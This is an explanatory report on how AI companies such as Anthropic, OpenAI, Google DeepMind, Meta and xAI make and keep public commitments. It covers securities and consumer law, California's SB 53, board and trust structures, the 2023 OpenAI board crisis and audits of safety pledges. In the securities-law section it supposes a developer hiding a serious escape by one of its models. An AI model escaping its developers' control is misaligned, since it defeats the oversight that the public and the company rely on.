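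Public benefit corporation status does more to protect directors who put the mission first than to punish those who don't. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit corporation could have turned him down. In 2026 a Delaware judge confirmed that such companies don't have to get the best price when they are up for sale.

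Companies can also rewrite the benefit they promise. Anthropic's 2021 certificate referred to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in documents a researcher had obtained from Delaware. The version dated May 7, 2026 refers instead to "the long term benefit of humanity". The change made little practical difference, since it's hard to think of a product that would satisfy one wording and violate the other. But it shows that a company can amend even its charter's purpose. The board and shareholders must approve amendments, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

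### What Anthropic tells investors

Before selling shares, Anthropic had to describe itself in a document that investors could sue over. In that document, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, it calls its legal structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. But it also writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic says it tries to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from AI, but gives no assurance that it will succeed.

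Anthropic also warns investors of the opposite risk, that its board might not decide in shareholders' favour if profit and the public benefit conflict. Together, these warnings leave the company free to put either one first. An investor who objects to an expensive delay for safety testing has been warned, and so has one who bought shares because of the mission and later finds that Anthropic put profit first.

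An earlier draft of Anthropic's IPO filing shows why the two might conflict. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns. Anthropic also wrote that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier. The draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, though Anthropic said separately that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

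The filing is also more cautious about slowing down than Amodei's essays are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow the pace of AI only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Slowing down only with the rest of the industry doesn't contradict Amodei, who asked for rules that bind everyone. But an investor could not reasonably take the filing as a pledge to slow down alone.

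People disagree about how frank the document is. Wang and Soni point out that few companies, if any, have told investors that their product might cause human extinction, and that Anthropic devoted roughly 80 of the draft's 261 main pages to risks. Zvi thinks the October filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both views can be right, because a long list of risks can still present extinction as just another risk, alongside lawsuits and power cuts.

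Some of Anthropic's other pledges are easier to test because someone can eventually count the money. It has promised at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the listing's valuation, to a public benefit fund, and its founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under the filing, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the special shares that elect most of them passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

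### Why vague optimism rarely leads to a lawsuit

To win a fraud case under the main federal securities rule, Rule 10b-5, an investor must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor;
- it did so knowingly or recklessly;
- the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling shares, or at least on a market price that reflected it; and
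- the investor lost money as a result.

Buyers who can trace their shares to a public offering can sue more easily. If the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can also sue and doesn't have to show that anyone lost money.

Vague optimism usually fails the test of materiality. Courts call it puffery and assume that reasonable investors ignore it. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a lawsuit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders who claimed that the company's code of ethics had misled them, because the chief executive had broken the code and resigned. The court held that such a code is inherently aspirational. Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", did not bind the company either, although it appeared in the 2004 prospectus.

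"We are committed to safety" would probably count as puffery. "We tested this model for biological weapons risk before release" is a statement of fact, and investors might have a case if it were false. Anthropic's statement that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI is an opinion. An opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or omits facts that undercut its basis, but it isn't fraud merely because it proves wrong.

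Warnings can mislead too. Facebook told investors that people could misuse its users' data, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over this. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it kept quiet about a serious escape by one of its models and then warned that its models might one day escape control.

Even a successful lawsuit of this kind protects investors rather than the public. If a company secretly skipped its safety tests, released its model early and made a large profit, its shareholders would have no losses to recover, however much danger the company had created for everyone else.

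### Misleading customers

Consumer-protection law covers people who buy a product rather than shares. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Consumers cannot sue under the federal law, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. In California, they can sue only if they lost money or property because of the deception.

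The law is most effective when a statement is precise. Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with certain cookies, then tracked them anyway. Because Google was already under an FTC order not to misrepresent its privacy practices, it had to pay $22.5 million in 2012. Without an earlier order, the FTC often obtains only a promise to stop.

False advertising law can cover statements made outside advertisements. In the 1990s Nike defended itself against reports of sweatshop conditions with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, and in 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the law can punish if it is false. Nike settled for $1.5 million without a trial on whether its statements were true. By the same reasoning, a blog post about safety tests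 might count as commercial speech if it helps to sell a chatbot. Since California changed its law in 2004, someone like Kasky would also have to show a loss of his own. A customer could argue that she paid for a subscription because of the claim, but someone who never bought one would have no case under that law, even if the model endangered them both.

### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

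Since January 2026, SB 53 has prohibited every frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, whether or not anyone has bought anything. Its casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk are the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

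The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as official documents, but not a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions to be exempt. Suppose a company announces that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and this turns out to be false. If careful tests had missed the problem, the exception would probably protect the company. If its staff sincerely believed the claim but had only questioned the model casually for an afternoon, the statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable.

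SB 53 also penalises some broken promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and failing to comply is a violation even if the company never lied. The developer can change the framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a company that expects to miss a safeguard can often weaken it instead, provided it does so openly and the framework still meets the law's basic content requirements.

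Only California's attorney general can sue for these violations. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller developer that makes a false statement. The maximum isn't much of a deterrent to the largest companies either. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. Several violations would cost more, though, and a public finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk might hurt it more than the fine.

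The attorney general has to find out about a violation before enforcing the law, so SB 53 protects certain employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities that it has broken the law.

### Reputation or cheap talk

Amodei argues that companies have reasons to behave responsibly even where no law applies, and calls this a "Race to the Top". If Anthropic adopts a practice, such as publishing its analysis of a model's risks, and some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety research also lets rivals copy a method easily.

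The argument is plausible because top AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection of how his competitors reacted, and companies may be interested in a practice without adopting it. Amodei also admits a tension in the strategy. A company has more influence over its rivals if it leads them, but to stay ahead it must keep improving its models, which speeds up the whole field.

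Critics regard unenforceable statements as free advertising. A company can win praise and recruits by promising to be careful, then drop the promise when it becomes expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's public benefit commitment to come when keeping it is costly. In September the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. The release broke no promise, because he had not offered to slow down alone, but it shows how little his call committed Anthropic to do.

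Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can enforce. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener have similar enough interests. AI companies and the public both want to avoid extinction, so a company's warning that its own model is dangerous deserves some trust. Their interests differ more on how much risk to accept for profit, so a company's assurance that a risky release is safe deserves less trust.

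The two views largely differ over how much a company loses by breaking its word. Ignoring conscience and the law, it has a reason to keep a promise if:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, L is what the company would then lose in staff, customers and trust, and G is what it gains by breaking the promise. Suppose a company could make an extra $500 million by skipping a month of promised tests. If outsiders had a 10% chance of finding out, the company would have a reason to keep its promise only if exposure would cost it more than $5 billion. If embedded evaluators raised that chance to 80%, a loss of just over $625 million would be enough.

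Reputation should therefore work best for promises that outsiders can check and that are little burden to keep, such as publishing a safety framework. Letting in evaluators is a greater burden but is easy to verify. Since Anthropic committed to it, OpenAI has promised to match it and the White House accord has recommended similar steps. Amodei can fairly claim this as support, though the accord also followed the attack on Hugging Face, and that attack gave every company a reason to look more careful.

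A promise to slow down is much harder to enforce through reputation. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has released a model, but the company could lose its place at the frontier during a long pause, and the researchers and customers who admired its restraint might still leave for a company with better models. Amodei doesn't rely on reputation for this, and asks Congress for a law that would slow his competitors too.

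## Promises of democratic control, and who controls the companies

OpenAI has talked about public control of AGI since 2016, mostly through Sam Altman, its co-founder and now its chief executive. Since then, both what it means by "democratic" and who controls the company have changed several times.

### An elected board for the world

When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). This describes who should have the technology but doesn't specify who should govern it.

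Altman brought up elections the following year, in a New Yorker profile by Tad Friend. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups (Lashinsky, 2016, *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*). Altman said OpenAI was working out how "wide swaths of the world" could elect the members of a new governance board. He added that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why the people who were got to decide what happened to him. According to The New Atlantis, he had been reading James Madison's notes on the convention that wrote the US Constitution.

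Altman's remark about an elected board offered the public more than any of OpenAI's later statements. But he did not say who could vote, when, or what the board could overrule, and OpenAI has never held such an election. The AI researcher Gary Marcus drew attention to this in 2024 in *Sam Altman, then and now*, which set the remark beside OpenAI's May 28 announcement of a safety committee that included Altman.

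OpenAI's charter of April 2018 doesn't mention votes or democracy. In it, OpenAI writes, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary has to act in someone else's interest, as a trustee does for a child, but the child doesn't choose the trustee or give the orders. Under the charter, OpenAI's governors are to act for the benefit of the public, which two years earlier was supposed to elect them.

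### The bounds and defaults of AI in 2023

ChatGPT's success made the question more pressing. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for "public consultation for major decisions" and for governance of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared". When an ABC interviewer asked Altman who should set limits for ChatGPT, he said society should. He imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions writing a document that AI developers would follow.

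On May 22, 2023, OpenAI went further in *Governance of superintelligence*, writing that people around the world "should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". It admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this, but said it planned to experiment. It kept that promise by announcing the Democratic Inputs grants the same month.

Bounds and defaults limit how an AI system behaves. Whether anyone should build superintelligence is a separate question, which OpenAI had already decided. It argued that stopping development would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail. It also proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could inspect the most powerful projects and restrict their use. Individual countries would still define what an AI may say. OpenAI did not explain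 how these national rules on speech would fit with defaults chosen globally.

### "The board can fire me"

At a Bloomberg technology conference on June 22, 2023, an interviewer asked Altman whether the world should trust him. He said it shouldn't trust any one person or company with this technology. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Analytics India Magazine quotes him as adding that the board "needs to be democratised to include all of humanity" over time.

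Altman had no special voting shares, and Robison (2023) reported that he had no equity in OpenAI. Earlier that month, Altman had said he didn't want to take the company public because, once it developed superintelligence, he expected to make decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely" (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*).

His remark at the conference was a statement of fact, and it was legally true. The board did fire him five months later, but he returned within days.

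### Democratic AI as AI made in democracies

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the Washington Post about "democratic AI". He asked whether the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or whether authoritarian states would use it to extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes him as saying that the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win. This time, the phrase "democratic AI" in his Post article had little to do with OpenAI's board.

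He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. His tone on China had hardened since the Bloomberg conference a year earlier, where he had doubted the common American claim that cooperation with China was impossible.

By this definition, an American company whose executives make every decision still produces democratic AI. A reasonable argument for this usage is that voters in a democracy can change the laws that govern its companies. But that protects the public only if legislators use their power, and Altman's essay asked them mainly to help the industry grow. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said the essay had an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for safety laws, replied in *CAIP Responds to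 Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that security and export controls were not enough.

### From democratic processes to "society" in 2026

Democratic decision-making came up again on April 26, 2026, when Altman (2026) put "Democratization" first among the five principles in *Our principles*. He wanted "key decisions about AI" to be made "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles, and not just made by AI labs". The word "just" leaves the labs a share of the decisions, and he didn't say how large. Under the same heading he promised to give everyone access to AI, treating access and decision-making as parts of the same idea. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the principles as more political than the 2018 charter and less concerned with AGI.

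OpenAI was also becoming more open about its own power. In a policy paper the same month, it warned that economic gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", The Decoder reported. But in June, when it set out which decisions democratic governments should make, it kept the final say over model releases.

In September, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman wrote that no single country or lab should gather outsized power. He welcomed federal rules but said companies needn't wait for legislation to start earning public confidence, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. By November 4 he was arguing that human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

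On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman published the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". He did not name a body, procedure or date for the decision. "Society" is vaguer than "people around the world", because a society can be said to have decided something either through an election or through a lack of strong objection.

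For now, OpenAI wants developers to agree on the limits among themselves. It would define thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test text has N pieces, and the model gives the piece that actually comes next a probability of pᵢ each time. Then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Companies could compare their models' perplexity only if they used the same text and divided it into pieces the same way. Before crossing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its model reliably. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the idea builds on an essay published eight days earlier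 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A voter who thinks AI should never be much smarter than people would have trouble turning that view into a perplexity score. Specialists would have to do it for her, and most of them currently work for the companies.

The essay reverses OpenAI's position in one respect. In 2023 the company thought it was impractical to stop, but Altman and Brockman now write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They ask other developers to make the same commitment. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether building a particular model would surrender that control.

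### What OpenAI pledged

| Statement | Who decides? | About what? | Pledge or aspiration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorker remark, 2016 | Representatives elected by much of the world | Not specified | A plan with no date |
| Charter, 2018 | OpenAI, on humanity's behalf | How to build AGI and use its influence | Mostly aspiration, with a pledge to stop competing with a safe project that gets close to AGI first |
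| Superintelligence post, May 2023 | People around the world | Bounds and defaults | Aspiration, with a pledge to experiment |
| Bloomberg conference, June 2023 | OpenAI's board | Altman's job | Neither; a claim about the board's powers |
| Washington Post essay, 2024 | The United States and its allies | Which countries lead in AI | Neither; a request to government |
| Principles, April 2026 | Democratic processes, along with AI labs | "Key decisions" | Aspiration, with a pledge to be open about changes to the principles |
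| Essay and post, November 2026 | Society | How far AI may exceed people | Aspiration, with a decision to publish OpenAI's perplexity results |

OpenAI's pledges covered things it could do without giving up any decisions, such as running experiments and publishing results. When it wrote about the public deciding something, it used "should", "need to" or "will have to". The 2016 remark comes closest to an exception, because Altman described a plan to hold elections, but an outsider could never have said when OpenAI had broken it.

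### The five days when the board had the power

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. The board had six members, down from nine, because the directors couldn't agree on whom to add. Its duty was to put the safety of humanity above the company's success or even its survival, according to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had collected about 70 pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #16*.

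By Saturday morning, two directors were asking Altman about coming back, but on Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) describes what happened next. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman out of the company. Sutskever also signed it and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft hired Altman and offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined him. OpenAI took him back five days after the dismissal.

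Altman refused to return to work with the same board. One director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that both the old directors and OpenAI's executives had to find the new ones reasonable. The executives therefore helped choose the board that was supposed to supervise them, over a weekend in which, he admits, there was no time for a rigorous process.

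In January 2024 Altman told an audience at Davos that "the board did have all of the power there". Two months later he gave Fridman a more accurate account, saying that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure". He also said that the episode made it harder to claim that the board could just fire him.

A law firm then reviewed the dismissal, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, as Fortune reported. According to the New Yorker investigation that Zvi summarises, the review dealt mainly with possible crimes and produced no published report. Altman said that every director who joined after his return received an oral briefing about it, but someone with direct knowledge told the magazine that this was a lie.

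The crisis is good evidence that a board cannot enforce a decision against nearly all of a company's staff when a rich partner is ready to hire them. It is weaker evidence that any board would have failed, because the directors gave few reasons at the time, and Altman said he couldn't get many answers himself. Some employees might have stayed if they had seen Sutskever's evidence. A law would also have been harder to escape. Researchers could avoid the board's decision by moving to Microsoft, but a federal order to stop the work could have applied to Microsoft as well.

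The public had no say in Altman's dismissal or his return. The letter can look like a democratic revolt because hundreds of people overruled a handful, but the signers worked for OpenAI, and Altman said that for many of them, company shares made up the great majority of their wealth.

### Directors who supervise themselves

The board that fired Altman had controlled OpenAI's business since 2019, when the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" company. Investors' returns were capped, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes cited by the New Yorker, he voted against it but the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI says several employees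 remember him abstaining.

The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake in the business. Whether the Foundation gained or lost money depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose the caps allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit got anything:

| Total paid out by the business | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
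|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if OpenAI creates as much value as its founders expected from AGI. In 2019, OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff. Zvi accepts that the capped structure was unsustainable in practice but says investors got their unlimited profits "in exchange for nothing".

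The Foundation can still replace the directors of the business, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. But all of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sit on the board of the business. If they thought the business was being reckless, they would have to overrule a decision that most of them had probably helped make. The power to replace directors is therefore least useful when the whole board is wrong, though they could still use it to remove a single colleague, including Altman.

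No one outside the Foundation elects its directors either. Altman told Fridman that the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" unless it adopts other rules. He wanted OpenAI's board "to answer to the world as a whole", as far as was practical. In July 2025 the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which advised the company on how to use its charitable resources, urged it to "Democratize Understanding and Influence". The restructuring three months later gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware some influence over OpenAI but created no seat for a representative of the public.

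### Anthropic's trustees

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they no longer trusted Altman. They created a different check on their own power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic described it publicly in September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI.

Anthropic designed the trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number it elects was to grow over time to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors and receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. To get a delay, they would have to elect directors who were willing to order one, and those directors do not have to follow the trustees' instructions.

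This avoids one weakness of OpenAI's structure, because the people who appoint most of the directors are not directors themselves. But under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The stock market listing in November 2026 made that rule less important to outside investors and more important to Anthropic's founders, who have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the rule still applies and the founders' votes count towards it, the other shareholders have at most 49.9% and could not change the trust on their own. The founders would also need votes from other shareholders. If the change required two-thirds of the votes, for example, they would need another 16.6%.

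After the listing, the trust still elects most of Anthropic's directors. People who bought shares that month can therefore profit from the company and more easily sue over its mission, but they can't take control of it.

The trust has not faced a test as severe as the one OpenAI's board faced. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei, staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The share price would also react within minutes, and a 10% fall from the listing's valuation of about $1.5 trillion would wipe out about $150 billion. The trustees own no shares, which should make it easier for them to resist such pressure, but the directors and employees might lose a great deal.

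The trust is supposed to serve humanity, but nobody elects the trustees, and Anthropic's staff write the principles that shape how its models behave. In *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?*, the historian Jill Lepore (2026) calls those principles a "striking transfer of public responsibility" from constitutional government to private companies.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold Alphabet shares with ten votes each and together control just over half of the votes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind later spent several years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Neither the ethics board nor the proposed structure would have given the public a vote.

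Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of shareholder votes at Meta. In 2009, the company promised Facebook users binding votes on some changes to the social network's policies, provided at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, it asked them whether to end this system. About 669,000 people voted, fewer than 0.1% of Facebook's roughly one billion users, and 88% of voters wanted to keep some form of it. The result wasn't binding because turnout fell short of the roughly 300 million required, and Facebook abolished the system.

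Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. He founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, a status it had given up by 2024. A public benefit corporation doesn't have to give the public any control, so giving up the status didn't break a promise of public control. But in March 2023, a few months before he announced xAI, Musk signed the open letter that warned against leaving decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders".

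### Why capital came with strings

OpenAI says it gave investors a larger role because building AGI is extremely expensive. In 2019 it wrote that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure balanced fundraising with its mission.

This is a better defence than it may sound, because even a generous cap can discourage investors. Suppose an investor thinks OpenAI has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times her money and will otherwise return nothing. Without a cap, she expects to get back ten times what she puts in on average:

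0.01 × 1,000 = 10

If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, an investor can expect only to get her money back, so she has no reason to take the risk. A charity that relied on donations would probably have fallen behind Google years ago.

The need for capital explains why investors must be able to make a profit, but not why they or the executives must control the company. OpenAI's early investors signed agreements stating that its duty to the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Microsoft invested in OpenAI while the nonprofit's board was legally in charge. Alphabet and Meta have millions of shareholders who know that the founders can outvote them, and Anthropic's shareholders accept that a trust elects most of the board.

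An investor might answer that founders with large stakes also want a profit, whereas directors elected by the public might shut down the company's best product. She would therefore pay less for shares in a company with elected directors, though no frontier developer has tried to sell such shares, so the size of the discount is unknown. Banks and electricity companies raise large sums even though regulators can limit what they charge or how much risk they take, which suggests that investors will accept public power over a company if they know the rules beforehand.

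### A world without an electoral roll

The second defence is that nobody knows how to hold a worldwide vote on AI. The New Atlantis considers an elected world board unlikely. It imagines Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, calling a summit of monarchs, serfs and peasants in 1712 to decide what his machine should be used for. The participants could hardly have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. Deliberation is also slow and tends to react to problems people have already seen. The essay concludes that Altman must choose between democratic control and a small elite that uses AI to remake the world.

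The argument about foresight applies to experts too. In his April principles, Altman admits that OpenAI's worries in 2019 about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, were misplaced. Newcomen's summit would have needed only enough foresight to make the next decision, and it could have met again for later ones. That answer fails if one of those decisions is irreversible, but a company's executives would then face the same problem.

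The practical problem is more serious. In his 2024 essay, Altman suggested the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's address system, as a model for international rules on AI. In 2000 ICANN tried something close to Altman's 2016 proposal when it let internet users around the world elect five of its directors, one for each region. About 34,000 people voted, and ICANN dropped direct elections two years later. Like Facebook's votes, this suggests that an open global election would attract few voters and that an organised group could easily win it.

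A company could avoid low turnout by choosing people at random. Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang made the case for this in Fortune in June 2023. The sample doesn't have to grow with the world's population. With n people chosen at random, the margin of error for an evenly divided opinion is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25/n)

A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether they represent a city or eight billion people. Drawing the sample is harder, because nobody has a list of everyone on Earth. Altman co-founded a project that might help, Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that links a digital token to each person's biometric data "for both utility and future governance", as quoted by The New Atlantis. But many people would have good reasons not to give a private company that data, and a list of those who did would not be a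 random sample of humanity.

The lack of a global electorate is a good reason for not holding the elections that Altman described in 2016, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI has taken none of the smaller steps. The Foundation could reserve a board seat for someone chosen by a citizens' panel in the countries where OpenAI has most of its users. It could also commit to obeying such a panel on one important question. Either step would still leave out most of the world, though less of it than the present board, which leaves out nearly everyone.

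### Access without a vote

OpenAI's third defence is that giving people AI gives the public power. *Built for broad benefit* describes a safer future as one in which "power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society withstand the risks. In his principles, Altman contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence with decentralised power held by people, and says the goal is to put truly general AI in as many hands as possible.

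Access does give people some power. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can use a chatbot to contest an eviction, and a small campaign group can produce research that once required a staff. Because several companies compete, users can also leave one whose rules they dislike. A government that allowed only its own officials to use AI would be far more dangerous to democracy than a company that sold it to everyone.

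But subscribers have no say in the company's decisions. The company can change how its model behaves, raise the price or withdraw the model, and cancelling a subscription doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous model.

OpenAI also accepts that access needs limits. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* warns against a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others, and also against one in which people lack broad control over the tools they use. Both concerns are sensible, but they conflict, so someone has to decide which abilities are too dangerous to sell. Giving more people access to the other abilities doesn't give them a say in that decision.

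## Safety pledges that were kept, changed or dropped

Companies decide which AI abilities are too dangerous to sell, and since 2023 they have published pledges about how they will make those decisions. Several groups of researchers have checked these pledges, but they can establish much less about what the companies did than about what they published.

### Half marks on the White House commitments

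In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and gave a company a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

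The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%).

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |
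| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Reporting abilities and limits | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score has two possible values because the paper lists Palantir, a data company, at 0% in one place and 100% in another. At least ten companies scored 0%, whichever Palantir figure is correct. Some of them may have good security but not disclose it, to avoid helping thieves. The high average for marking AI-made content is also misleading, because half the companies made no audio or images and passed automatically.

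A company could earn a point without keeping the spirit of its promise. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So 53% is the share of items for which companies published some evidence, and the share they fulfilled could be higher or lower.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found that the first seven signatories were doing more testing and marking more AI-made content. But Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who later worked on the scoring study, said it wasn't clear whether they would have done so anyway.

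### The review behind the July 2026 headlines

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from WBUR's public radio programme Here & Now, reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from safety measures. The study, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

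The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

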